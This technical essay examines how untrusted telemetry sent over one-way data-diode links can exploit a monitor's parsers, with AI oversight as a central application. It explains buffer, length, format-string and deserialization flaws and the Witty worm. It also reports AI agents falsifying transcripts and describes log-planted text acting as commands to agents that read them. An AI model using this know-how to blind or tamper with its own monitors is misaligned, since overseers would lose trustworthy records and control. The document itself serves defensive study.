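# Parser and protocol exploits sent over one-way telemetry links to a monitor

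## One-way links, monitors and parsers

A monitor is the software, machines and people that receive reports from a computer system, here called the watched system, and use them to judge whether it is behaving as it should. These reports, called telemetry, consist of logs (dated notes of single events), metrics (repeated measurements, such as memory use), traces (the path of one request through several programs) and captured content such as files or transcripts. The monitor cannot assume that the telemetry is truthful, because an intruder may control the watched system or because the system's own conduct is in doubt. In AI oversight, the watched system is the AI system together with the machines it runs on.

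Some monitors get their telemetry over a one-way link, which carries data from the watched system to the monitor and nothing back. A power company might use one to show turbine readings on an office network without giving anyone on that network, including an intruder, a route to the turbines. MITRE's *Directional Network Link*, an entry in a public catalogue of cyber defences, describes the same arrangement for industrial safety systems, whose data people can then view but not alter. The link restricts the direction of the data but does not make its contents safe. The monitor's software still has to read whatever arrives, and a malformed record can crash that software, make it produce wrong results or let an attacker take control of it.

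### How a data diode works

An administrator can set a firewall to pass traffic in one direction only, but *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) points out that an attacker who finds a flaw in the firewall's software can rewrite its rules. A data diode enforces the direction in hardware. The common design is optical. *What Happens When You Push OPC UA and MQTT*, by Loke, an engineer who used to install such equipment at industrial sites, describes a laser on the sending side, a photodiode (which turns light into an electrical signal) on the receiving side, and no return fibre. Builders often start with ordinary two-way parts and, according to *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2022), remove the transmitter from one side and the matching receiver from the other. No command can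 then reverse the flow, because the hardware needed to send data back is missing.

Story and den Besten built a data diode for about $70. They bought two media converters, small boxes that turn the electrical signals of an Ethernet cable into light, joined them by fibre, and covered the receiving box's transmit port with electrical tape. Ethernet devices negotiate before they send anything, so the sending box would not work until it received light. They used an optical splitter to feed some of its own light back into it. Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000, which may be one reason they are still used mostly in nuclear plants and in government networks that handle classified information.

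Monitoring is an established use of diodes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), official guidance on joining networks of different sensitivity, names diodes among the usual components of such connections and lists a central audit or monitoring system that gathers data from several networks as a typical application. The Uptime Institute (2026) reports that a global colocation operator, which houses other firms' computers in its data centres, is exploring diodes.

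Overseers of AI systems have a further reason to be interested in one-way links, because an AI agent may be able to reach its own logs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) observes that most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Agents have also tampered with records themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found small-scale falsified passages in roughly 7% of the agent transcripts they evaluated. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, concludes from that incident and others like it that logging systems must run on infrastructure the agent cannot reach. A one-way link to a separate store could meet this requirement. The agent can add records,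 but it has no session on the monitor's machines, cannot see the monitor's conclusions, and has no ordinary means of editing what it has sent. So far this is more a proposal than a practice. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting advanced AI against the most capable states, class a misaligned model as a form of insider threat but leave measures specific to it for later versions. OPSWAT, which sells diodes, already markets them as a way to contain AI agents.

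### Why each side needs a proxy

Much of the software that sends telemetry uses TCP, which requires two-way communication from the first packet. The sender requests a connection, the receiver accepts, and the sender confirms. No data moves until this handshake is complete. The receiver then acknowledges the data that arrives, and the sender retransmits anything unacknowledged. A diode blocks the receiver's reply to the opening request, so the sender never transmits its first log record.

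The remedy is a pair of proxies, programs that each stand in for the absent end of the connection. The sending proxy, on the watched system's side, completes the handshake, acknowledges the data, extracts the records and passes them to the diode. The receiving proxy, on the other side, opens a new TCP connection to the monitor's software and delivers the records. Chan and Zhou note that any replies from that software stop at the receiving proxy. An acknowledgement to the watched system therefore shows only that the sending proxy has the data, not that the monitor does. Loke uses "data diode" for the hardware alone and "unidirectional gateway" for the hardware plus both proxies. In Loke's experience, one gateway can carry several protocols at once, including syslog, a long-established format for log messages.

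Between the proxies, the data usually travels by UDP, a simpler protocol that sends packets without waiting for a reply. Ending one protocol and continuing in another is called a protocol break, and is itself a defence. The receiver cannot request lost packets again. Story and den Besten sent a gigabit of random data through their diode 10,000 times with netcat, a standard networking tool, and 93.89% of the transfers arrived intact. Their program, pydiode, compensates for losses by sending everything twice by default. It ends each transfer with a digest, a short value computed from all the data, so the receiver can check whether anything is missing.

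### What a parser does, and how it fails

Take one log record, which might come from any watched system:

`{"time": "2026-11-03T14:07:22Z", "source": "worker-07", "event": "file_read", "message": "read 3 files from /data/reports"}`

The example has four fields: a time, the name of the source, an event type and a free-text message. Their close equivalents in OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model*, part of an open standard for telemetry, are Timestamp, Resource, EventName and Body. OpenTelemetry's *Data Model Appendix* shows that syslog also has one field for the event type and another for a free-form message, which is usually human-readable. A monitor can check the first three fields of the example against a time format and lists of known sources and event types, but the message can hold almost anything. The watched system supplies all four fields, including the time. OpenTelemetry's format has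 a separate field for when the collection system saw the event, but this second time is independent of the watched system only if a collector on the monitor's side fills it in.

A running program holds the record as a structure in memory, with each field in its own place. To send the record, the program has to serialize it, which means flattening it into a row of bytes. The text between the curly brackets above is one serialization, in a format named JSON. Other formats are more compact. The time takes up 20 characters in JSON, but OpenTelemetry defines it as a 64-bit count of nanoseconds since the start of 1970, which takes up eight bytes.

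A parser turns incoming bytes into structures a program can work with. It has to determine where each field begins and ends, what type of value the field holds, and how to handle bytes that break the rules of the format. Parsers are difficult to secure because they run before anybody knows whether the input is valid. For example, a program has to find the time field before it can check that the field holds a valid time.

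While a parser works, it keeps bytes in buffers, which are areas of memory reserved for data in transit. Suppose a program reserves a 200-byte buffer for the message, but the record declares the message to be 5,000 bytes long. The program should reject the record or reserve more room. If it copies all 5,000 bytes into the buffer anyway, the surplus overwrites adjacent data that the program needs for other purposes. This is called memory corruption, and often it just crashes the program. But a sender who knows enough about the program can choose surplus bytes that change what it does next, or even make it run the sender's instructions. An exploit is input prepared to take advantage of a flaw in this way.

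An attacker with the cruder aim of denial of service tries to crash the monitor or give it more work than it can finish. This does not require memory corruption. By default, Linux gives a program a 213-kilobyte buffer for UDP packets waiting to be read, which holds less than two milliseconds of traffic at a gigabit per second. When the buffer is full, the operating system discards new packets, and the records in them are lost. Story and den Besten ran baseline tests on Linux without an attacker and traced 99.99% of the lost packets to this buffer filling up when the receiving program was briefly too slow.

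### One record from end to end

The example record begins in the emitting process, the program on worker-07 that read the files. Its logging library fills in the number and the folder in a message template and serializes the result. The library is a parser of sorts, since it has to interpret the template. The record then goes by TCP to the sending proxy, where the operating system's network code parses the packets and the proxy's own code finds where each record ends. If the watched system is hostile, it may also control this proxy, so the monitor gains little from any check made there. The diode transmits the record as a pattern of light without parsing it.

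The receiving proxy is the first software on the monitor's side to handle the record. Beneath it, the network card's driver and the operating system read the headers, the addressing information at the front of each packet. The proxy's parser then reads any header the sending proxy added. In pydiode, this header is seven bytes long and contains an identifier for the chunk of data the packet belongs to, the number of packets in the chunk, the packet's position among them, and the length of the packet's contents. Parsing this header is about as simple as parsing gets, but it still involves reading a length that comes from the other side of the link.

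The collector comes next. It gathers records from many sources and forwards them. *Data pipeline*, from the documentation for the open-source collector Fluent Bit, lists that collector's stages in order: input, processors, parser, filter, buffer, routing and outputs. Fluent Bit uses "parser" only for the stage that converts unstructured messages into structured ones. In the wider sense, the input stage also parses, because it must read a network protocol before there is a message to convert. In the example, the collector finds the four fields in the JSON text and may drop, alter or add to the record before forwarding it.

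Collectors commonly re-encode records before passing them on, so a decoder has to undo the encoding at the other end. Red Hat's *OpenTelemetry data model* describes a collector that gathers logs from a cluster of machines and sends them in OTLP, OpenTelemetry's transfer protocol, which the log store Loki can accept. The decoder in such a system is easy to overlook because it is part of the store's intake code, not a separate program, yet it parses every record. The database then does more parsing. It needs the time as a number to sort by it, and if it offers text search, it has to split the message into words.

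The record may now sit untouched for months until an analyst runs a search that returns it, such as one for every file_read event from worker-07. The query tool parses the analyst's request and then the database's reply, which contains the message text exactly as the watched system wrote it, unless an earlier stage changed it. If that text can trigger a flaw in the query tool, it won't do so until a search returns the record.

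The last parsers are in whatever displays or reads the message. If the analyst uses a web page, the browser's HTML parser handles the message. If the analyst uses a text terminal, the terminal program parses it and treats certain byte sequences as commands to move the cursor or change a colour. Increasingly, the first reader is a language model. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies check their own agents' transcripts: automated monitors flag some of them, later filters discard some of those, and people review the rest. A model's tokenizer is an ordinary parser that cuts text into the units the model processes. The model then interprets the text with no firm line between data and instructions. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for AI agents, includes a scenario in which text planted in a log file becomes a command to the agents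 that read it.

The monitor's parse surface is all the code that untrusted telemetry can trigger before anything has checked it. For this short record, that includes a network driver, an operating system, a proxy, a collector and a decoder. If no earlier stage checks what the message contains, the surface also includes the database, the query tool, and the screen or the model.

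## What a one-way link guarantees and what it does not

It is tempting to think that a one-way link makes a monitor safe from the system it watches. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Nothing can travel from the monitor to the watched system over the link.
2. An attacker who wants to control a computer has to get something back from it.
3. The watched system therefore cannot control the monitor.

A well-built data diode makes the opening claim true, but only for that link. OPSWAT warns of staff who connect a temporary two-way cable to troubleshoot, and of side routes such as cellular modems and USB drives. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) describes a less obvious route, the covert channel, in which two programs communicate through something not meant for communication. For example, one program can signal another by taking up so much memory that the other's request for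 memory fails. Sandhu put the possible rate at several million bits per second where nobody has tried to limit it. A monitor that shared a physical machine with the watched system could leak information this way even with a perfect diode between them.

### Why control does not need a return path

An attacker does not need to get anything back from the monitor to exploit it, so a one-way link does not rule out an attack. Most people picture a remote attack as an exchange in which the attacker types a command, reads the result and decides what to type next. The result helps the attacker choose the next command, but the computer would run the same commands if the attacker never saw any results.

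*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) describes an imaginary vending machine that sells coffee for ten cents and has two states. A nickel moves it from the first state to the second, where it waits for the rest of the money. If the customer then inserts a quarter, the machine returns it, gives no coffee and stays in the second state, however many times this is repeated. Bell and LaPadula included this oddity deliberately, to show that a model can reveal behaviour the owner would not want. Someone who knew the machine's rules could insert one nickel and leave without looking, certain that the next customer to insert a quarter would get no coffee.

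The same holds for programs in general. If a program is in state $s_t$ and receives the input $x_t$, its next state is

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t)$$

where $f$ stands for everything the program's code does with its input. A diode leaves $f$ exactly as it was. It only prevents the sender from seeing $s_t$. A sender who knows $f$ and the starting state can calculate $s_t$ instead, and can look for a series of inputs that ends in whatever state the sender wants. A sender who is unsure of either has to guess. That makes the attack harder, sometimes much harder, but not impossible.

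A monitor also can't avoid the problem by refusing to let telemetry affect it. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), in which Kenneth Biba set out the Biba integrity model, defines observing information as testing it in a way that leads the observer into one of several distinct states. A monitor that ended up in the same state whatever arrived would not be observing anything. The watched system therefore always has some influence over the monitor, if only over whether the alarm sounds. The danger comes from flaws that add states the designers never intended, such as one in which the monitor runs the sender's instructions. Biba's list of ways to attack a system from outside includes "the supplying of false data". In Biba's model, even an ordinary request from one program to another is one-way, so the requesting program receives no indication of whether the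 request succeeded unless the other program sends a separate signal back.

### What the link still guarantees

A diode still greatly limits what an attacker can do. The watched system has no interactive session on the monitor, so it cannot list files there, or read an error message and try again. It also cannot find out which collector the monitor runs by querying it, because no answer comes back. Even if the watched system gets its own code running on the monitor, that code cannot send stolen data or report results over the link, though it can still receive new instructions hidden in later telemetry.

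A one-way link gives the watched system a firmer guarantee than it gives the monitor, because somebody who takes over the monitor cannot use the link to send anything back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes diodes for AI data centres for this reason. A diode there would continuously emit a small amount of information, agreed in advance by the company and its auditors, and nobody could use it to send malicious commands to the servers. Auditors could then check, for instance, that a data centre was still running an audited model and not training an unaudited one. The auditors' computers would also get some protection, but from the small, agreed format rather than from the diode.

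### Secrecy and integrity give opposite answers

Two models from the 1970s help explain why a diode can seem both right and wrong for the same job. The Bell–LaPadula model deals with secrecy. Bell and LaPadula define a compromise as unauthorized access to information, which does not include damage to it. In Sandhu's version of the model, every program and every file has a secrecy label $\lambda$. A program $s$ may read a file $o$ only if $\lambda(s) \geq \lambda(o)$, and may write to it only if $\lambda(s) \leq \lambda(o)$. Information can then move only from less secret places to more secret ones.

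Under these rules, an unclassified program may write to a secret file and so may ruin it, which Sandhu calls a curious aspect of the rules. Some systems prevent this by letting programs write only at their own level.

The Biba model deals with integrity, by which Biba means that a system can be trusted to follow a defined code of behaviour. Its best-known form reverses both rules. If $\omega$ is the integrity label, a program $s$ may read a file $o$ only if $\omega(s) \leq \omega(o)$ and write to it only if $\omega(s) \geq \omega(o)$. Information can then move only from more trustworthy places to less trustworthy ones.

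A monitor ought to rank above the watched system on both scales. The watched system should not learn how the monitor judges it, and the judge should be more trustworthy than the judged. Telemetry therefore travels upward on both scales, which Bell–LaPadula allows and Biba forbids. Other uses of diodes come out differently:

| What crosses the diode | Secrecy (Bell–LaPadula) | Integrity (Biba) |
|---|---|---|
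| Turbine readings, from a power plant to its office network | Allowed, if the office is cleared to see them | Allowed, because the plant is the more trusted side |
| Files, from an unclassified network to a secret one | Allowed | Forbidden, if the unclassified network is less trusted |
| Telemetry, from a watched system to its monitor | Allowed | Forbidden |

Story and den Besten note that the Bell–LaPadula guarantee holds even if an attacker has taken over the system that holds the secrets. The power plant satisfies both models, which may be why people so easily assume the same safety in cases that satisfy only one.

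Combining the models does not help. Sandhu points out that if each program and file has a single label for both secrecy and integrity, the two sets of rules together forbid any flow between levels. Separate labels allow some flow, but a monitor would still have to read data less trustworthy than itself.

Biba knew that the strict rule would stop programs from reading a lot of data, and offered looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity drops to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read, and it may no longer change anything above that level. A monitor would drop to the telemetry's level as soon as it read the first record. The MITRE report says that this policy "has rather disagreeable behavior", since a program can recover its level only by starting afresh. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything and keep its level,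 but it has to validate the data itself. A monitor that takes in raw telemetry through a diode and checks it in software is in effect following the ring policy, so its integrity depends on the quality of the checking code.

Biba proved that under both the strict rule and the low-water mark policy, information cannot gain integrity as it passes through a chain of programs and files. Taken literally, this would make monitoring pointless, because an alarm that a monitor computes from untrusted logs would be no more trustworthy than the logs.

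David Clark and David Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, offered a way around this. They were thinking of business records, which a clerk types in and which end up in accounts that a company has to rely on. Their model divides data into constrained items, whose integrity the system protects, and unconstrained items, which could contain anything. Only an approved program, called a transformation procedure, may change a constrained item. Before such a procedure takes in an unconstrained item, someone must certify that, for every possible input value, the procedure will either produce a valid constrained item or reject the input.

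For the log record in the previous section, the procedure would check the time, source and event, limit the length of the message, and write out a new record. It would discard anything else. The hard part is handling "every possible value", including malformed bytes. A procedure that checks every field correctly but crashes on a bad length would fail certification. Even a certified procedure guarantees only what it checks, so if the watched system reports reading three files when it read three hundred, the false record still passes.

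### The 2026 guidance on diodes and parsers

In January 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from Australia, Canada, the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*. The guidance is about industrial equipment, not AI, but its advice on diodes is the clearest official statement of what they do not do.

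The agencies' guidance says a diode "solely ensures data directionality" and does not provide the wider protection of a cross domain solution, which is a set of controls for moving data between networks that trust each other to different degrees. The agencies do not count a diode as cross domain if it passes untrusted content to software parsers on the more trusted side to be made safe. At a minimum, they would expect hardware to verify the content's structure, to reduce the risk from flaws in software parsers. They also reject using one diode in each direction with software on the trusted side that handles the untrusted content and coordinates the two-way traffic, calling this an anti-pattern, or a common design that people should avoid.

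The agencies' next tip seems to conflict with this. They say diodes can be useful for bringing data that is hard to inspect into isolated networks, such as logs and network captures going into an isolated security monitoring environment.

The two pieces of advice are compatible because one applies only to isolated environments. Data must be safe before it enters a network that people depend on for other things, and a diode with a software parser behind it cannot guarantee that. An isolated monitoring environment can accept data that may be hostile, provided that a successful attack cannot spread beyond it. In terms of the older models, a cross domain solution resembles a Clark–Wilson procedure that makes untrusted data fit for use. The isolated environment is closer to Biba's low-water mark, since its owners trust it no more than the data it reads and do not let it control anything more trusted.

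If a site has to cut itself off during an attack, NCSC suggests that a diode carrying telemetry out of it may be able to stay connected. It adds that operators may need extra monitoring to check that the values received fall within expected ranges.

### What vendors claim

Companies that sell diodes often claim more. Owl Cyber Defense's *7 Myths About Data Diodes* calls the design "impervious to malware, zero-day attacks, and configuration mistakes". In OPSWAT's *MetaDefender Diode X™ for High-Security IT Infrastructures*, Toussaint promises that a breach of a low-security network "cannot physically propagate to the high security network", and that "there is no attack surface to exploit".

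These claims have some merit. If "impervious" refers to the diode's optical hardware, it is fair, since malware cannot add a missing transmitter. An attack on the receiving side also cannot travel back through the diode to a sender in a high-security network. Elsewhere, OPSWAT describes data leaving a high-security network and says, more carefully, that the technology protects the systems that produce the data. But Toussaint also recommends diodes for moving files from low-security networks to high-security ones, where the diode leaves the inbound path open. OPSWAT seems to know this, since its product scans files with more than ten anti-malware engines and sanitizes over 220 file types before they cross. These steps would be unnecessary if no breach could travel with the data.

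Andrew Ginter, who works for Waterfall, another maker of one-way hardware, accepts most of the official criticism. In *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, Ginter agrees that the simplest inbound diodes will forward attack data and writes that some vendors' claims "are not defensible". But Ginter finds the advice confusing unless readers apply it to data going into an industrial network, because most one-way hardware in industry sends data out. That is a fair point about power plants, but a monitor receives data, so the advice about inbound links applies to it.

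Ginter also defends using gateways in both directions, as long as they carry separate flows. Splitting one protocol so that requests go in through one diode and answers come out through the other is a problem, because attackers control compromised machines with this kind of loop. Ginter reads the guidance as recommending hardware checks on inbound data while also approving a buffer network between two one-way devices where software does the checking, and sees this as a contradiction. Ginter considers both useful but the hardware check stronger. This seems right, because the buffer network limits what an attacker can reach after defeating the software, while the hardware check may stop the attack from reaching any software.

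### What a compromised monitor costs

If the watched system exploits a flaw to run its own code on the monitor, the damage depends mostly on what else the monitor is connected to.

The first case is a computer in a locked room, where a diode feeds telemetry in and the only output is a red light that a guard can see. The attacker's code can keep the light off while the watched system misbehaves, or flash it so often that the guard stops paying attention. It can also alter the stored records, which may ruin a later investigation. But it cannot spread to other machines, and it has no practical way to send out what it finds, unless somebody carries a disk out of the room. The owners have lost their monitoring, and they may be worse off than with no monitoring at all, because they still believe the light. They can wipe the computer and reinstall its software, but if they then feed the saved telemetry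 through the same parser to see what they missed, the record that carried the exploit will compromise the computer again.

A compromised monitor is more dangerous if it can shut down the watched system, because the attacker's code can then block a necessary shutdown or cause an unnecessary one. Which of these matters more depends on the attacker. An intruder in a power station may want the turbines to stop, whereas an AI system trying to escape oversight would presumably want to keep running. The monitor's commands also create a return path to the watched system that bypasses the diode. A monitor that can only send "stop" can reveal very little. One that can choose among 16 commands, such as different speed limits, sends back four bits of information with each command, which the attacker's code could use to report what it had found.

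NCSC advises designing monitoring systems to observe and analyse, with no direct control over industrial equipment. Under Biba's low-water mark policy, too, a monitor that has read untrusted telemetry should not be able to operate a trusted switch. Overseers of AI systems may find this advice hard to follow, because the main reason for having a monitor may be to stop the system quickly. Giving the switch to a person helps less than it might seem to if that person sees only what the monitor displays.

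The third monitor is joined to a corporate network so that analysts can use it from their desks. This connection can make a compromise far more damaging than in the other two cases. The monitor may hold passwords for other machines and logs from many of them. The attacker's code can use these for lateral movement, which means going from one computer to the next and gaining access along the way. If the corporate network connects to the internet, the code can also send stolen data to an outside server.

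If the watched system can reach that same server, it regains the two-way communication that the diode was meant to prevent. Its commands go in with the telemetry, and the results come out through the corporate network. The owners have accidentally built the loop that NCSC and Ginter both warn against, with an office internet connection in place of the second diode. OPSWAT claims that no malware, "AI or not", can bypass a diode, provided that the receiving network is properly segmented, or divided so that a compromised machine can reach only a few others. To prevent this loop, the segmentation must control what the monitor can send to the rest of the company and to the internet.

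## How a log record can take control of the program that reads it

Suppose an attacker controls worker-07, the machine in the example record, and wants the monitor to do more than store what it receives. The attacker has to find a point where the monitor's code relies on a property of the record that nobody has checked. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces how attackers learned to do this and treats every successful exploit as evidence of "someone's incorrect assumptions" about what a system can compute. These assumptions are usually reasonable, and they may hold for every record the programmer has seen.

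### A field longer than its buffer

The source field can overrun its buffer, as the 5,000-byte message did, if a programmer expects short machine names, reserves 64 bytes for the field and never checks its length.

The harm this does depends on what lies next to the buffer. A running program keeps short-lived data in a region of memory called the stack. Each time one of the program's functions calls another, it also leaves a return address there, which is where the processor should resume when the called function finishes. If the buffer is on the stack too, a long enough source name runs past its end and overwrites the return address. When the function finishes, the processor jumps to the address given by the new bytes. In the classic buffer overflow, that address is inside the buffer, where the sender has put machine instructions.

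Bratus and colleagues stress that the program itself carries out much of the attack. Its copying loop moves the bytes, and its return instruction jumps to them. Attackers made more use of the program's own code once some systems had a non-executable stack, where the processor will not run stored instructions. In 1997 the researcher Solar Designer avoided this restriction by pointing the return address at code already in memory, in the standard C library. By 2000 other researchers were chaining several pieces of existing code together. In this kind of attack, the long source name contains only addresses and data, which determine which parts of the program's code run and in what order.

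Monitors still have flaws like this. Suricata, an open-source program that inspects network traffic for signs of attack, used a stack buffer to prepare certain data for saving. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-22262*, oversized data could overflow this buffer in versions before 8.0.3 and 7.0.14.

### A length that disagrees with the data

JSON marks the end of a string with a quotation mark. More compact formats often put the string's length in front instead, so the message "read 3 files from /data/reports" would arrive as the number 31 followed by 31 bytes. The parser has to take this number from the sender, which can write any number there.

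If the record declares 20 bytes, the parser takes "read 3 files from /d" as the message and starts reading the next field at "ata/reports". A hostile sender can choose the leftover bytes so that they form a valid field, perhaps one that an earlier check would have rejected if it had detected it.

If the record declares 5,000 bytes but contains only 31, a parser that doesn't check the length reads on into the memory that follows. The stored message then includes 4,969 bytes of other data, which could be part of another machine's records or a password. On a two-way link, the sender may be able to retrieve this data. A diode prevents that, but the data still ends up in a log that people may copy or share. The program may also crash if it tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access.

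Lengths can also go wrong in arithmetic. Computers store most numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a 16-bit number cannot exceed 65,535. Suppose a program adds ten bytes to the declared length, to leave room for a label, and keeps the sum in 16 bits. If the record declares 65,530 bytes, the sum is

$$(65{,}530 + 10) \bmod 65{,}536 = 4$$

so the program reserves four bytes and then copies 65,530 into them. This mistake is an integer overflow. GCVE's *CVE-2026-22264* (2026) records one in Suricata with a different result. When Suricata generated an excessive number of alerts, the overflow could make it go on using a piece of memory that it had already released. By then the memory may hold something else, possibly data that came from the sender.

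### A field reused as a file name, query or template

A field of the right length can still be dangerous if the monitor does more than store it. Suppose the collector keeps a separate file for each machine and names the file after the source field, so the example record goes into /logs/worker-07. The programmer expected the field to hold a name, but the operating system treats it as part of a path, in which two dots mean "the folder above this one". A source field containing dots and slashes can therefore make the collector write outside /logs, in any folder where it has permission to write.

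This is path traversal. The sender chooses both the source, which determines where the file goes, and the message, which supplies part of its contents. If the computer later runs the file or loads settings from it, the sender may gain as much control as a buffer overflow would give. Memory safety does not prevent this, because the program never writes outside its own memory.

Database queries have a similar weakness if a program builds them by pasting text together. A dashboard might look up earlier events of the same type by putting the event field between quotation marks in a query. If the field contains a quotation mark, the database treats the rest of the field as query code, and may delete records or return the wrong ones.

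Programs written in C often produce log lines with printf, a function that takes a template followed by the values to insert in it. A careless programmer may pass the message itself as the template, and this works until a message contains a percent sign, which printf interprets as the start of a code. Most of the codes insert text or numbers, but Bratus and colleagues describe one that makes printf store in memory the number of characters it has produced so far. Few programmers realized that a sender who controls the template can use this code to change memory that has nothing to do with logging. Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, also came from interpreting logged text as a template.

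### Serialized data that builds objects

After parsing the example record, a program has four pieces of text. Some serialization formats can also encode objects. A record in such a format names a type of object, and the program that reads the record builds an object of that type, running whatever code the type requires. This lets two copies of the same program exchange dates, tasks or error reports without anyone writing a separate parser for each.

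Some formats let a record name the type of object that the program reading it should build. In an unsafe deserialization attack, a hostile sender exploits the programmer's assumption that records will name only the types the program normally exchanges. The sender can name a different type, such as one that runs a system command while the program is building it. The program can therefore run the sender's code even if it follows the format's rules perfectly.

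Wazuh, an open-source security monitor, had two flaws of this kind in 2026. A large Wazuh installation has several worker nodes, which handle reports from the machines it protects, and a master node that coordinates them. The CVE Program's *Wazuh Cluster vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Insecure Deserialization* (2026), a March entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, describes a flaw that let anyone in control of a worker run code on the master as root, the account with full control of a machine. In April Maher Azzouzi reported another flaw with the same effect, which Zero Day Initiative's *Wazuh Cluster DAPI Protocol Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) made public in August.

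An attacker must already be running code on a worker to exploit either flaw, so a log record could not have done so directly. But an attacker who first took over a worker through a flaw in one of its parsers could then have taken over the whole monitor. A diode would not have stopped this, because traffic between the monitor's own machines does not cross it.

### Weird machines

Researchers in language-theoretic security see all these flaws as one phenomenon, the weird machine. In their view, a flawed program contains a second, accidental computer, and the attacker's input is a program for it. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* dates the term to a 2009 talk.

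The instructions of this accidental computer are side effects of the flawed code. One is the printf code that writes a number to memory. Bratus and colleagues find another in the memory allocator, the part of a program that hands out blocks of memory and takes them back. One widely used allocator kept a list of free blocks and stored the list's links between the blocks. If an overflow changed those links, the allocator's normal operation would copy bytes chosen by the attacker to an address the attacker also chose. To build an exploit, an attacker looks for places where input can alter the program's internal state, works out which effects are reliable enough to serve as instructions, and combines them.

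Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, gives the idea a formal definition. It starts with the machine that the designer had in mind, which has a limited set of states, like the vending machine that Bell and LaPadula imagined. The real program is an imitation of that machine, and it runs on a general-purpose computer that has vastly more possible states. Dullien divides the computer's states into three sets that do not overlap:

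$$Q_{\text{cpu}} = Q_{\text{sane}} \cup Q_{\text{trans}} \cup Q_{\text{weird}}$$

A sane state corresponds to a state of the intended machine, such as "record stored, waiting for the next one". A transitory state occurs between two sane states, for example when the parser has filled in three of the four fields, and always leads to the intended state whatever else arrives. All other states are weird. For example, a monitor is in a weird state if part of a source name has overwritten a return address, because no state in the designer's plan corresponds to it.

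The processor keeps running after the program enters a weird state. The rule $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t)$ still holds, so input still moves the program from one state to the next, but the sender now chooses among transitions that nobody designed.

Dullien argues that complexity helps attackers, and illustrates this with a toy server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under its own 32-bit password. The server counts as secure if an attacker who makes $n$ attempts has at most an $n/2^{32}$ chance of getting a particular secret, which is no better than guessing. One version of the server keeps everything in a plain table and searches the whole table each time. The other is faster because it uses linked lists, in which each entry holds the address of the next. Dullien then imagines an attacker who can flip any one bit in the server's memory. This attacker can exploit the linked-list version, but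 Dullien proves that the table version remains secure.

The proof shows that two programs with the same purpose can differ greatly in how much an attacker can gain from a single error, which is a reason to prefer simple data structures in a monitor even if they are slower. The proof does not apply to real log collectors, which are all more complex than this server.

Bratus and colleagues also recall the Good Times hoax, a warning from the days of text-only email that reading a certain message would harm the computer. Experts laughed, because plain text could not do that. A few years later, email programs began to display web pages and run code inside messages, and the advice not to open suspicious email became sensible. A monitor can change in the same way, so a message that is harmless in a text file may become dangerous once somebody adds a dashboard that displays it as a web page.

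The remedy in language-theoretic security is to define exactly which inputs are valid, as a grammar does for a language, and to reject everything else before any other code uses it.

### The Witty worm

In March 2004 a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, spread through monitors made by Internet Security Systems (ISS), including RealSecure and BlackICE. These products inspected network traffic for attacks. Some of those attacks targeted chat programs, so the products contained parsers for several chat protocols, one of them ICQ.

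The ICQ parser had a buffer overflow that was very easy to reach. Network packets carry port numbers that indicate the sending and receiving programs. CERT/CC's *Internet Security Systems Protocol Analysis Module (PAM) does not properly handle ICQ* (2004), a notice from a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, explains that the products treated any UDP packet from port 4000 as a message from an ICQ server. Weaver and Ellis (2004), in *Analyzing the Attacker*, add that the parser ran regardless of the packet's destination port, even if no program on the computer was waiting for the packet. One packet could overwrite the return address with the location of instructions in the same packet. On Windows, RealSecure and BlackICE ran with system privileges, which gave those instructions control of the whole machine.

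The security firm eEye discovered the flaw on 8 March and told ISS, which released corrected versions on 9 March. The release notes for BlackICE did not mention a security fix. eEye published a general description on 18 March, and the worm, called Witty, appeared the following evening. The fix had been available for ten days, but for most of that time customers had no particular reason to install it.

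The best measurements come from *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (2004), by Shannon and Moore of CAIDA, an internet measurement centre in San Diego. They used a network telescope, a block of internet addresses with almost no real computers behind them. The block made up about 1/256 of all addresses and Witty picked its targets at random, so about one in every 256 of its packets arrived there.

The telescope received its first packet from the Witty worm at 8:45 p.m. Pacific time on 19 March. The worm infected 110 machines within 10 seconds and 160 within 30 seconds. After about 45 minutes it had reached almost all the vulnerable machines, of which Shannon and Moore estimated there were at most 12,000. The infected machines were then sending a combined total of more than 11 million packets per second.

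Each infected machine sent 20,000 copies of the worm to random addresses, overwrote about 65 kilobytes at a random place on its own disk, and repeated this until somebody restarted it or it crashed, often permanently. Half the infected machines were inactive after 12 hours. Shannon and Moore think disk damage was the main reason, although network operators were also blocking the packets and owners were cleaning their machines. They point out that the worm got in through security software that every victim had taken the trouble to install.

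Witty did not need a reply from any of its victims. According to Weaver and Ellis, the worm's author could not have compiled a list of vulnerable machines by probing them, because vulnerable and patched machines reacted the same way to anything short of the attack itself. The worm spread too fast at first to have started from one computer, and they conclude that the author probably launched it from machines the author already controlled. They could not establish a motive, but suggest the author may have wanted to blind ISS monitors while attacking something else.

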